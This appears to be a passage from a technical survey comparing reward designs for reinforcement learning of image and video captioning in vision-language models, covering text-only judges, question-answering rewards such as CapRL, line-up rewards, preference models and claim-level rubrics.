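Sarch and colleagues also trained separate policies, each on 100,000 prompts from a single category, and tested each on all six categories. On Qwen2.5-VL, training on any one of the other five categories lowered the captioning and instruction-following score by 15.8 to 35.5 points. On the newer Qwen3-VL, the drop was 6.9 to 13.9 points.

Visual skill carried over between some checkable categories. Training on spatial tasks raised the STEM score by 3.5 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 6.6 on Qwen3-VL, and STEM training raised the chart score by 3.6 on Qwen3-VL. But there were also losses between these categories. On Qwen2.5-VL, for example, chart, STEM and spatial training each lowered the score for grounding, counting and search by 3 to 4 points. The losses involving descriptions were several times larger.

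Training Qwen2.5-VL only on captioning and instruction following also lowered its scores in the other five categories, by 2.1 to 7.7 points. Terse answers can't explain these drops. Sarch and colleagues suggest that each category trains its own way of reasoning. Policies trained on spatial tasks wrote an average of 1,983 words of reasoning before answering, compared with 414 for captioning and 76 for knowledge and recognition. A policy that has learned to reason briefly about a photo may stop reasoning too early on a spatial puzzle. However, Sarch and colleagues call this analysis descriptive, and it doesn't establish that the change in reasoning causes the change in scores.

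A mixture of the same size avoided the problem. When trained on 100,000 prompts drawn from all six categories, both models improved in every category, by 0.3 to 4.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.9 to 5.2 for Qwen3-VL. If the categories had equal shares, only about 17,000 of those prompts were open-ended. This suggests that a developer may need far fewer judge calls than the full mixture requires, which matters for the cost argument.

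We don't know how small the share of open-ended prompts should be. Sarch and colleagues compared four ways of weighting their categories and chose equal shares, which gave an average gain of 5.8 points, against 4.8 to 5.2 for the other three. But that experiment covered only the five checkable categories, so it gives no evidence on whether open-ended prompts should be a sixth of the data or a fiftieth.

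### Evidence from other datasets and models

Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on their own broader mixture and on three open datasets, including ViRL-39k and the *OpenMMReasoner* data. They used the same settings and number of steps each time, so differences in training method don't explain the mixture's advantage. On captioning and instruction following, it scored 13.7 points higher than the next best dataset. On STEM, it scored 45.3, slightly below the *OpenMMReasoner* data (46.2) and ViRL-39k (47.0). Excluding descriptions is therefore still a reasonable choice, and even a slightly better one, for a developer who wants a model only for mathematics and science.

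They also tested the finished *OpenMMReasoner* model, which was trained from the same Qwen2.5-VL. It scored 47.8 on the captioning and instruction-following benchmarks, 17 points below Qwen2.5-VL. This agrees with the Vero experiments but is weaker evidence, because Zhang, Wu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on 874,000 worked solutions, which may have caused some of the drop.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept captions in their training for *OneThinker*. They rewarded captions and answers to open-ended questions using POLAR-7B, a reward model that scores how similar a response is to a reference. They report that training improved Qwen3-VL-8B on all three of their caption benchmarks, including a rise from 47.3 to 57.9 on an image benchmark. But when Sarch and colleagues ran the trained model on their own three benchmarks, it scored 65.1, compared with 78.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

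Both results can be right, since the two sets of benchmarks measure different things. A model can get better at producing captions that resemble references while getting worse at conversation and following detailed instructions. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 340,000 worked examples, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. They tested removing some types of task from the training data, but not captioning.

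Even the full *Vero* mixture doesn't always help. Five of the six starting models improved on captioning and instruction following. The sixth, a version of Qwen3-VL already trained for long reasoning, fell from 81.4 to 80.7, with a loss of 6.4 points on the chat benchmark.

### How far the result reaches

The models in these experiments have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The losses were smaller on Qwen3-VL, which suggests that a stronger starting model might keep more of its ability to write descriptions, but two models of similar size are too few to establish a trend.

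The three benchmarks are a more serious limit because they test conversation and instruction following, and none specifically tests whether a caption is accurate and complete. The fall from 64.8 to 26.8 is so large that captions almost certainly got worse too. The rise to 70.6 is weaker evidence about captions, particularly since the evaluation judges come from the same model family as the training judge. A policy that has learned to score well with one Qwen model may also score well with another.

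Sarch and colleagues also did not try simpler ways of preventing the collapse. They set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so nothing in the reward or the update favoured the model's old way of writing. A penalty might have helped, although it normally applies only to the prompts in training and would protect descriptions indirectly at best. A developer could get around this by including description prompts with no reward and applying only the penalty to them, which would require no judge.

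Another option is to mix supervised examples of good descriptions into the reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the full *Vero* data left the captioning and instruction-following score almost unchanged, at 64.1, so imitation can apparently preserve these abilities. But fine-tuning on another dataset, FineVision, lowered the score to 52.2, so the choice of examples would clearly matter. A developer could also avoid using a judge by keeping only the instructions that code can check, which might still teach the policy to write at length.

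*OneThinker* offers the only hint about the penalty. Feng and colleagues used a small weight of 0.01, and their model still scored 13 points below its starting point in the Princeton evaluation. Either the penalty was too weak or the earlier fine-tuning had already damaged the model. In the second case, a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model would have helped preserve that damage.

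## The case for one judge that scores the whole response

The easiest way for a developer who keeps description prompts in training to score the responses is to ask a language model for one number. *Vero* does this with a single judge prompt for four datasets, which include one-sentence captions, dense captions and open-ended questions about images. For a fifth dataset, half of the accuracy score comes from the judge and half from code checks.

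A language model judge can recognize that a "scarlet disc" may be a red frisbee, so the policy is free to use any wording. One reference per prompt is enough, and some developers use none. The judge can also assess qualities that nobody has reduced to a rule, such as whether a Twitter caption is upbeat when the user wants it to be. A list of correct facts about the photo can't show that. A mid-sized open model can serve as the judge without further training. If the judge rewards the wrong thing, the developer can edit a sentence of its prompt and start again.

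A judge can also be too generous without harming training. GRPO compares only captions of the same photo, so adding two points to all their scores doesn't change the update.

### How the judge in *Vero* scores a caption

For each rollout, the judge, Qwen3-32B, receives the user's prompt, the response and the reference answer, but not the photo. Sarch and colleagues tell it that the conversation involves an image it can't see, and instruct it to "Use the reference answer as ground truth for any visual content" and to accept any valid variation of the reference.

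The judge then considers eight qualities: naturalness, coherence, helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, level of detail, and how well the response follows the user's instructions. The prompt gives them no weights, but it requires a lower score for padding and a score of 1 for any response that comments on its own quality.

Next the judge writes a short explanation, followed by a score s from 1 to 10. Its thinking mode is off, so it does no long reasoning beforehand. The training program rescales the score to run from 0 to 1:

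accuracy reward = (s − 1) / 9

A score of 7 becomes 0.67. Accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and formatting 0.2, so a well-formatted caption with a 7 gets 0.73 in total, and each further point from the judge adds about 0.09. A well-formatted, correct answer to the seagull question gets 1.

### From chat to images

Sarch and colleagues adapted this prompt from *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Some of the wording appeared earlier in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which contains a prompt for a model to act as an impartial judge, compare answers with references and give a rating from 1 to 10.

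These Olmo 3 models read only text. About a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts for the reasoning models (21,387 of 104,869) are general chat, and Qwen3-32B judges the responses to them. It scores each response from 0 to 1, comparing it with a reference answer if the prompt has one and otherwise judging quality alone.

GPT-4.1 extracted some of the references from existing training data. The developers then sampled eight responses to each of the corresponding prompts and measured their word overlap with the reference. They dropped prompts where the average overlap was below 0.1 or above 0.8. Word overlap therefore helped choose the prompts, even though a judge scored the rollouts.

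In *Olmo 3*, the reference helps the judge, Qwen3-32B, but the judge can often check an answer without it, for example when a user asks for the capital of Australia. *Vero* uses the prompt for images, and there the reference is the judge's only evidence about the image. *Vero* also removes an assurance that valid variations can get a full score, which probably makes the judge a little stricter about departures from the reference.

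Other developers reward similarity to a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) finds that simply adding a reference to a judge's prompt brings only modest improvements, because the judge gets little guidance on how to use it. In RefMatch, one of the paper's alternatives, the judge picks which of two responses is more similar to the reference in meaning and style. POLAR-7B, the reward model for captions in *OneThinker*, also measures similarity to a reference, without access to the image. If similarity is the only reward, the highest-scoring caption is the reference itself, including any mistakes in it.

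*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes a trained judge that compares each response with a fixed reference and outputs its confidence that the response is better. The policy can therefore get a higher reward by surpassing the reference. For captions, this would still leave open how a text-only judge could check whether an extra detail is true.

### An awning that the reference doesn't mention

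Suppose a photo shows a bakery with a red awning, and the reference is "A woman walks past a bakery in the rain." One rollout adds "with a red awning" to this sentence and another adds "with a green awning". The judge in *Vero* receives only text, and nothing else in that text concerns the awning. It can't tell which caption is true, because if it prefers "red" here, it would also prefer "red" if the awning in the photo were green.

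However, if the judge rates red awnings as more plausible, it may score descriptions of them slightly higher. A policy trained on those scores could learn to name typical colours instead of the colours shown.

The judge must give a score even though its instructions conflict. It will mark down both awnings as unsupported if it treats the reference as a complete description of the image, but mark both up if it treats an awning as a valid variation with a good level of detail.

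Suppose an image shows a red awning that the annotator's description omits. Two of eight rollouts mention a red awning, two mention a green one and four mention none. A strict judge might give a 6 to the captions that mention an awning and a 7 to the rest. The advantages are then −1 and 1, and the policy learns to omit whatever the annotator omitted. A lenient judge might instead give an 8 to the captions that mention an awning, in which case the captions with the false green awning get an advantage of 1, the same as those with the true red one.

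Leniency does less harm if the policy already perceives images accurately. If nine in ten of its claims about awnings are true, rewarding true and false claims equally adds about nine true details for every false one. This may be how a text-only judge improves captions: its rewards lead the policy to write more fully, and the accuracy comes from the policy's existing vision. But for details missing from the reference, the policy has no incentive to examine the image more carefully or to leave out a colour it is unsure of.

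More detailed references would reduce the problem, since a dense caption would probably mention the awning, but it might still omit the pattern on the woman's umbrella.

### Judges that see the image

A judge that sees the photo can compare the awning with the caption directly. In *RubiCap*, Huang and colleagues used a holistic judge of this kind, without a reference, as a baseline. Such a judge can verify only what it can make out, so if the name over the bakery door is too small for it to read, it can't tell whether the caption has the name right. A reference could supply the name, so giving the judge both the image and a reference should work better than either alone, though the developer would have to decide which to trust when they disagree.

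A judge that receives the image doesn't necessarily use it. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) describes a failure in which a judge picks the better of two responses more often than chance, yet would give about the same scores without the images. This can happen because the better response is often also more fluent, longer or better formatted. The paper connects this failure to a known weakness of vision-language models, whose attention to the image falls as they generate more text. A judge that writes an explanation before its score therefore gives the score when its attention to the image is lowest.

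One remedy is to have the judge describe the images, list the claims in each response and check those claims against its description before it gives scores. Without extra training, this order improved the judge's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on comparisons of edited images and by 1.7 on visual reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced the judge's picture with either a blank square or a picture from another example. They then swapped the order of the two responses and measured how often the judge still preferred the same one. The judge was less consistent with the wrong picture than with the blank square. They attribute this to the judge describing the wrong scene accurately and then finding that both responses conflicted with it. A developer could run a simpler version of this test on a caption judge by shuffling the photos. If the scores don't fall, the judge is scoring the text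 alone.

Judges that see images can also require a lot of computation. *Innovator-VL* (2026), a report on a model for scientific images and text, uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B as its judge, which has seven times as many parameters as the judge in *Vero*. To save computation, it checks each answer with rules first and uses the judge only for open-ended questions and answers that the rules reject. This saves no judge computation on description prompts, because the rules would reject nearly every caption. A vision-language judge also can't check an awning unless the developer includes the photo in its prompt.

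### Reward models trained on preferences

Many developers train a scorer instead of prompting one. *ASTERISM* (2026) notes that recent multimodal models often combine verifiable rewards with rewards from preference models. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes such a system in detail. Xiaomi's team collected open-ended prompts, had several vision-language models respond and used an advanced vision-language model to rank the responses in pairs. They then trained one reward model for text prompts and another for prompts with images. Both learned from the standard Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

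P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that A is preferred. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The scores also don't measure truth directly. The image reward model learns to prefer the correct awning colour only if the ranking model detected such errors often enough.

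Sarch and colleagues applied their own recipe to the same model Xiaomi had started its reinforcement learning from, then tested the resulting model alongside Xiaomi's.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Xiaomi's training | *Vero* training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about images | 75.7 | 79.2 | 75.1 |
| Instruction following | 88.4 | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| Verifiable instructions | 69.2 | 66.1 | 78.7 |

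*Vero* has the better average, but mainly because of the instructions that code can check. On conversation, Xiaomi's model gained 3.5 points and the *Vero* version lost 0.6, although the evaluation judges came from the same family as the judge in *Vero*. This is some evidence for a trained reward model that sees the image, but not strong evidence, because the two runs also used different prompts and training settings, and the *Vero* recipe raised the conversation score of four of its other five starting models.

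Results from text-only training are also mixed. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used a reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter model for open-ended chat. It scored about 13 points higher on average than the model Chang and colleagues had trained with BLEU as the reward. Chang and colleagues had found a much smaller gap between the two kinds of reward in their own comparison. The models in the newer comparison differ in more than the reward, since one of them learned to think before responding. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using language models as judges worked as well as or better than using trained reward models that output only a number. The judges also produced the highest win rates on the hard prompts of a chat benchmark.

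The variants differ most in what they know about the photo:

| Variant | Evidence about the photo | What it can check | Can it tell red from green? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only judge with a reference, as in *Vero* | Reference | Agreement with the reference, quality of writing | Only if the reference gives the colour |
| Text-only judge without a reference, as in some *Olmo 3* chat | None | Writing, relevance, plausibility | No |
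| Similarity model, as in *OneThinker* | Reference | Closeness to the reference | Only if the reference gives the colour |
| Image-seeing judge without a reference | Photo | Whatever it can see | Yes, if it looks |
| Image-seeing judge with a reference | Both | What it can see, plus facts in the reference | Yes, if it looks or the reference gives the colour |
| Preference-trained model that sees images, as in the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* | Photo | Resemblance to preferred responses | If it learned to care about colour |

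### What a single number hides

Of the eight qualities in the *Vero* prompt, only accuracy is directly about whether the caption is true. If a judge rated each quality from 1 to 10 and took the average, a caption with a 1 for accuracy and 10 for everything else would get 8.9. Real judges don't calculate scores this way, and a sensible one would give a badly wrong caption a much lower score. But the prompt doesn't specify how much lower, and the weight given to accuracy may vary from one photo to the next.

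The judge's explanation might note that the colour is wrong and the description otherwise excellent, but the reward uses only the score.

A single score also gives the developer little information. In the training run for one Olmo 3 model, the judge's scores rose steadily, both with and without references. The developers take this as a sign of better responses. If a vision-language model's scores rose the same way, the developer couldn't tell from the curve whether its captions were becoming more accurate, more detailed or just closer to the prose style the judge scores highly.

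One judge prompt may also not be enough. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models, argues that the right check depends on the task. For example, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics but not when the task is to copy text from an image. The models' developers therefore built a separate scoring module for each domain, with a custom judge prompt where a judge is needed. They also recommend testing each module on typical responses before training. The two awnings would be a good test for a caption judge.

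### Judge scores and right-or-wrong rewards in one batch

Developers usually train on description prompts together with questions that have checkable answers. A maths reward is 0 or 1, while judge scores for captions of the same photo may differ by only a point or two. The way the developer calculates the advantage then affects how much each prompt influences the policy.

The table shows the size of the advantage in three groups of eight rollouts. In each group, four rollouts get the higher of two rewards and have a positive advantage, while the other four get the lower reward and have a negative advantage. The last column assumes a typical spread of 0.5 for maths rewards and 0.2 for caption rewards.

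| Group | Divided by the group's spread | Not divided | Divided by the task's typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, four right and four wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Captions, four 8s and four 7s | 1 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Captions, four 9s and four 5s | 1 | 0.22 | 1.11 |

*Vero* uses the first method, the standard one in GRPO, which gives all three groups the same influence.

Olmo 3 uses the second. Its developers stopped dividing by the spread because the division gives too much weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong. Without the division, a one-point difference between captions also counts for little, as it probably should. But the maths group now has nine times the influence of the captions with 7s and 8s, and more than twice the influence of the captions with 9s and 5s, which differ a lot in quality.

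The results in *Olmo 3* fit this pattern. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose from 75.9 to 88.2 on a benchmark of checkable instructions, but only from 50.6 to 52.1 on a chat benchmark. The training rewards for checkable instructions were 0 or 1. The advantage formula may not be the cause of the difference, since checkable instructions also had more training prompts and are easier to learn from.

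The third method, which Feng and colleagues designed for *OneThinker*, divides by a running estimate of how much rewards vary within each type of task. A large difference between captions then counts about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer in maths, and a small difference counts for less. This doesn't establish whether a particular one-point difference is real, but it prevents the smallest differences from having the largest possible effect.

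Balancing the rewards doesn't remove every conflict between tasks. Xiaomi's team put all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and divided by each group's spread, but found it hard to match the results of training on one task at a time. They suspect response length is part of the reason, because reasoning tasks pushed the model towards longer responses while counting and locating objects pushed it towards shorter ones.

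## The case for turning a description into questions with known answers

A judge's score is an opinion that the developer can't check against a stored answer. In *CapRL*, Xing and colleagues instead count a caption as good if a reader who can't see the image can use it to answer questions about the image. For example, a reader asked for the colour of a frisbee can answer if the caption mentions "a red frisbee", but not if it says only "a dog in a park".

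Turning a description into questions with known answers makes exact match usable again. The question "What colour is the frisbee?" has one stored answer, and a program can compare the reader's answer with it. The program never checks the caption itself, so the policy can use any wording that lets the reader work out the answer.

### How CapRL computes its reward

Xing and colleagues collected photographs, charts and documents from the web and open datasets. Before any training, they had Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, write five multiple-choice questions with answers for each image.

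A model can guess that the grass in a park is green without seeing the photo, so every caption would get the same reward on a question about the grass. To remove such questions, Xing and colleagues had a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answer each question several times with the image and several times without it. They kept a question only if the small model was usually right with the image and usually wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. Training on 20,000 examples with the discarded questions gave an average score 1.1 points lower than training on 20,000 with the kept ones. The gap may be small because the filter is strict and many of the discarded questions were hard to guess without the image.

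During training, the policy writes several captions of an image without seeing the questions. The reader, a text-only language model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, receives one caption and one question at a time, with instructions to answer strictly from the caption even if the answer seems obvious. An extra option lets it answer that the caption doesn't contain the information. That option never matches the stored answer, so it gets no reward, but without it the reader would have to guess and would be right about a quarter of the time.

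The program draws N questions at random from those stored for the image, and the reward is the reader's average accuracy:

reward = number of correct answers / N

The same question can be drawn more than once, with its options in a new order each time. Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options, and shuffling averages out this bias. The trained model's average score across five benchmarks was 47.3 with one draw per caption and 48.4 with four, and eight draws brought no further gain. Even eight calls to a reader of this size should take less compute than one call to the judge in *Vero*, which has about ten times as many parameters.

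Only the final comparison with the stored answer is exact and verifiable. The reward also depends on one model having written that answer correctly and another reading the caption accurately.

### One caption and four questions

Suppose the dog photo has four questions, the program asks each of them once, and the caption is "a brown dog catches a blue frisbee in the park".

| Question | Stored answer | Reader's answer | Score |
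|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the dog? | Brown | Brown | 1 |
| What is the dog catching? | A frisbee | A frisbee | 1 |
| What colour is the frisbee? | Red | Blue | 0 |
| What is behind the dog? | A bench | Can't answer from the caption | 0 |

The reward is 2/4, or 0.5. Correcting the colour would raise it to 0.75, and adding the bench would raise it to 1.

The true caption "outdoors, a chocolate-coloured puppy snatches a scarlet disc" scores 0.75 if the reader connects "scarlet" with red and "disc" with frisbee. Word overlap ranked these two captions in the opposite order.

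If the third rollout in the group is "a dog in a park", it answers none of the questions and earns 0, so the group mean is about 0.42. The advantages are then 1.07 for the scarlet disc, 0.27 for the blue frisbee and −1.34 for the dog in the park. The update still makes the false blue frisbee caption slightly more likely, because it answers two questions correctly while the short, accurate caption answers none.

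### What the training achieved

Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and then had a text-only model answer the questions of 11 benchmarks from its captions, a test that closely resembles the reward. The average rose from 39.9 to 48.3, the same as for captions by the 72-billion-parameter model that wrote the training questions. (Two versions trained with judges as the reward reached 42.5 and 38.4.)

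The largest gain was on infographics, from 40.2 to 64.8. An infographic can contain dozens of labels and numbers, and the untrained model probably left many of them out of its captions. The score rose from 64.1 to 70.6 on SEED, a general test of image understanding, but only from 22.6 to 23.4 on a set of visual mathematics problems.

The training probably taught the policy to describe more of what it could already recognize. The model that filtered the questions was the one the policy started from, so before training, the policy could already answer nearly all the remaining questions when asked directly. Xing and colleagues likewise describe the result as unlocking the model's existing potential.

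Training with one question for each of 20,000 images raised the average on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, while using two or three questions per image raised it only to 48.5. The policy writes its caption before anyone asks a question, so its best strategy is to mention whatever a question might cover. This may explain why so few questions are enough. The habit also carried over to other kinds of image: training only on charts and documents improved results on general images too.

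A less direct test uses the captions as training data. Xing and colleagues had the trained model caption large sets of images, used the captions to pretrain new vision-language models, and tested those models on 12 benchmarks. These models see the test images themselves, so the test doesn't use a text-only reader. The first two columns of scores are for models built on Qwen2.5, and the last is for a model built on InternLM2.5.

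| Captions used in pretraining | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion (InternLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None at this stage | 55.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| ShareGPT4V, 1 million images | 56.7 | 59.0 | 56.4 |
| DenseFusion, 1 million images | 57.1 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| CapRL, 1 million images | 59.7 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| CapRL, 5 million images | 62.0 | 63.8 | 62.2 |

The datasets' different images could explain some of the gap, but new captions alone raised the smallest model's average from 57.1 to 59.9 when Xing and colleagues added them to the DenseFusion images. The gains were again uneven. With a million images, the smallest model scored 6.8 points higher on infographics than with DenseFusion but 0.9 points lower on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs.

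CapRL's captions also did well in direct comparisons by another team. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to compare each model's captions in pairs with those of three other models, on a scale where 0 is an even match. The CapRL model averaged 17.6, and the model it started from averaged −6.9.

### Questions about video

In *CapRL++* (2026), Xing and colleagues extended the method to video, where a caption should also include when things happen. Some of the new questions are about subjects, actions and objects, as they would be for a photo. Others are about times, such as when a man first opens a blue door, and can't be answered from a caption without timestamps.

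The reward adds two small terms to the reader's accuracy. One checks that the timestamps are valid and in chronological order, and the other discourages very long captions. Training starts with images and continues with about 20,000 questions on video clips, most shorter than 30 seconds.

This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's caption score from 41.2 to 47.5, measured by how well a text-only model could answer questions about the videos from the captions. A 235-billion-parameter model scored 46.0 on the same test. On a benchmark for locating events in time, the trained model's score rose from 10.4 to 21.4.

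The captions also worked better than GPT-4o's for further pretraining on the same videos, with the smaller of two models averaging 45.9 against 39.6. About four-fifths of that gain came from three benchmarks that test whether a model can find the right moment in a video. The policy learned to write timestamps because the questions required them, and models trained on its captions then got better at locating moments in a video.

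The principle also works for generating images from descriptions. Xing and colleagues rewarded an image generator when a vision-language model could answer questions about the text prompt from the generated image alone. The generator's score for following prompts rose from 59.9 to 71.8.

### Picking the described series from a line-up

*LineupRL* replaces the questions with a task in which a text-only reader must pick the described time series out of four, so nobody has to write questions.

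Zhang et al. trace the idea to earlier work on image captioning (Luo et al., 2018; Dessì et al., 2023; Chaffin et al., 2024), which rewarded a caption if a retrieval model could use it to find the right image among others. Such a retrieval model has to learn from paired images and texts, and no comparable collection exists for time series. Zhang et al. therefore use an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters as the reader.

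They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model that Xing and colleagues had started from, but on line charts. They tested its captions with two readers that were not used in training. With captions the model wrote before this training, the readers found the right series 55.0 percent of the time on one benchmark and 75.1 percent on another, where chance is 25 percent. With captions it wrote afterward, they found it 70.9 and 88.6 percent of the time, more often than with captions from a 72-billion-parameter model.

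The training also improved a measure that the reward doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues checked what share of reference captions followed logically from the generated ones, and it rose from 29.6 to 40.0 percent on the first benchmark and from 35.2 to 61.1 percent on the second. The policy had no access to these references, so this is fairly good evidence that its descriptions improved in general.

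When Zhang and colleagues instead drew the three wrong series at random, the policy earned more reward, but its captions implied 35.4 percent of the references on average, compared with 50.6 percent when the wrong series had similar statistics. A random series often differs from the right one in its overall level, so a caption that gives the rough level is enough to identify the right one. The line-up can also be too hard for the reader. When the reader had 7 or 3 billion parameters, training did not increase the share of the references that the captions implied.

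### Other uses for a caption

Answering questions and picking from a line-up are two ways to measure usefulness. *Re³Cap* lists a third, in which an image generator produces a picture from the caption and the reward depends on how closely it matches the original.

*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) rewards captions for supporting a safety decision. A picture can hide a harmful request, for instance as printed words, while the user's text looks innocent. The policy first writes a caption for the picture and then answers the user. A text-only model answers the same question from the caption. If a judge finds that the two answers agree on how safe the request is, the caption earns a score for how much it covers. Otherwise it earns nothing.

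Average safety scores rose by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four starting models. However, the text-only model and the policy can agree and both be wrong. If the description omits the dangerous detail, the text-only model may miss the danger just as the policy did, and the caption still earns its score. A separate reward for the policy's own answer should catch some of these cases. The judge that scores coverage doesn't see the picture either, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure whether the description is correct.

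### Claims that nobody asks about

Suppose the policy adds "while a child in a yellow coat claps" to its caption of the dog, and the photo shows no child. None of the four questions is about a child, so the reward stays the same.

Tang and colleagues report that this happens in practice. In the later stages of training, their captions became markedly less correct while the reward kept rising. They conclude that the policy learned to answer the questions while inventing details that the questions didn't cover.

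If each question tests one claim, five questions leave at least 25 claims untested in a caption with 30. The policy can't predict which claims will be tested, so it can't limit its errors to the rest. If questions often ask about colours, the policy is rewarded for getting colours right in general, but this doesn't help with the kinds of claim that questions rarely cover. In one example from *CapRL*, the caption for an image of a couple on a garden bench includes a guess that the woman's dress is from the 1940s or 1950s. A question writer limited to what the image shows would probably not ask about that.

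Even when a question covers a claim, a false answer scores the same as a missing one. Suppose the policy's guess that the frisbee is red has a 30 percent chance of being right. If the policy writes "red", it gets the colour question right 30 percent of the time, and if it leaves the colour out, it never does. It therefore earns more reward on average by stating a guess as fact, even when the guess is probably wrong.

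The video results are consistent with this. On a benchmark of objects in videos, the trained model's captions covered 54.8 percent of the facts in the references, up from 29.9 percent, but the references supported 70.6 percent of the captions' claims, down from 80.3 percent. If each supported claim corresponds to one fact in the references, the number of unsupported claims roughly tripled.

Xing and colleagues reply that longer captions leave more room for small errors and occasional hallucinations, but also contain many true details that the references omit. That is surely part of the explanation, but on another benchmark the share of supported claims still fell from 89.4 to 82.3 percent, even though they used denser references and accepted plausible details that the original references lacked.

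The evidence is better for photographs. On an image benchmark, training raised the coverage score from 59.3 to 73.7 and the factuality score slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, so the image model described much more without becoming less accurate. But its factuality score was still below the 72-billion-parameter model's 83.8. The two models had tied when a reader answered questions from their captions, so that test didn't measure how often their claims were true.

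Asking more varied questions should narrow the gap. Xing and colleagues used two models to write the questions for *CapRL++*, while Tang and colleagues used four and averaged ten questions per image. More questions still wouldn't cover a child that the caption mentions but the image doesn't show, so Tang and colleagues added a second reward that checks the caption's claims against the image.

A line-up has a milder form of the same weakness. An invented value lowers the policy's reward if it leads the reader to the wrong series, but not if the rest of the caption still points clearly to the right one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee that every statement in a caption is correct.

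### Errors in the questions

If the question writer had recorded the frisbee as blue, the reward would favour the false caption over the true one. The filter in *CapRL* should remove many such errors, because a second model has to give the stored answer when shown the image. But both models belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family and may make some of the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues built a CapRL-style reward for time-series charts to compare with their own reward. A vision-language model wrote 95,329 questions with answers, which they checked against the underlying numbers. Only 27.9 percent of the questions passed, while 21.5 percent had the wrong stored answer and the rest were ambiguous, impossible to compute or otherwise wrong. These charts had no value labels, so the error rate for ordinary photographs is probably much lower.

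They then trained only on questions that had passed, and the captions still got worse at identifying the series. The readers' accuracy fell from 55.0 to 44.8 percent on one benchmark and from 75.1 to 59.9 percent on the other. This is probably because 99.4 percent of the remaining questions offered four time intervals as the options. One caption mentions 21 points in time but no values. The stored answers were correct, but the questions covered too little of what a description of a time series should contain.

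### Readability

A language model can find an answer in a repetitive, badly organized caption, so the reward does little to improve the policy's writing. The caption of the couple on the bench has 11 numbered points, including two about the same dress and two about the same flag.

Rewarding a caption for the questions it can answer encourages the policy to write at length, since a longer caption is more likely to contain any given answer. When Xing and colleagues trained on video without a length penalty, more than 30 percent of the captions became so long that the program had to cut them off. With the penalty, the captions were shorter and the benchmark scores were about the same. But the penalty applies only to captions longer than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. *BalCapRL* (2026) addresses style directly by adding a language model's score for clarity, fluency and coherence.

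How much this matters depends on what the description is for. Xing and colleagues want captions for pretraining, where coverage probably matters more than style. Someone who types "Please describe this photo" into a chat window is unlikely to want 11 numbered points. For the prompt in *Vero* that asks for a short, upbeat Twitter caption, this reward would favour a long list of what's in the photo. Better questions about the image wouldn't fix that, so the developer would again need a judge.

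## The case for judging a caption claim by claim

A judge can check a caption's claims one at a time, such as whether the frisbee is red, instead of rating the whole caption, and a program can turn the verdicts into a reward. Developers who work this way argue that a language model answers a small, definite question more reliably than a question about overall quality. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, add that scoring the whole caption lets a policy earn points through style.

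Separate verdicts are also more informative than one score. The developer can count hallucinations and omissions separately and decide how much each should cost.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true of the image, so hallucinations lower it. Recall is the share of the important facts that the caption mentions, so omissions lower it. A judge can measure precision from the image and caption alone, but to measure recall it also needs a list of the important facts, which usually comes from a reference.

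Suppose the list for the dog photo has six facts: there is a dog, it is brown, it is catching a frisbee, the frisbee is red, the setting is a park, and there is a bench.

| Caption | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog in a park" | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "A brown dog catches a blue frisbee in a park" | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "A brown dog catches a red frisbee by a park bench while a child in a yellow coat claps" | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.80 |

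F1 combines the two numbers and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A policy can get perfect precision by writing only "a dog", and it can raise its recall by listing everything the photo might contain. Any reward that uses both must therefore set how much each one counts. With equal weights, the three captions score 0.67, 0.73 and 0.83, so the caption with the invented child does best. With 70 percent of the weight on precision, they score 0.80, 0.76 and 0.77, and "A dog in a park" does best.

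### A rubric for each photo

*RubiCap* (Huang et al., Apple and the University of Wisconsin–Madison) creates a separate rubric for every training image. Five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each write a caption. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the image, the five captions without the models' names, and a caption that the policy wrote before training. It accepts a detail as correct if at least three of the five captions include it. For each accepted detail that the policy missed or got wrong, it writes a pass-or-fail criterion.

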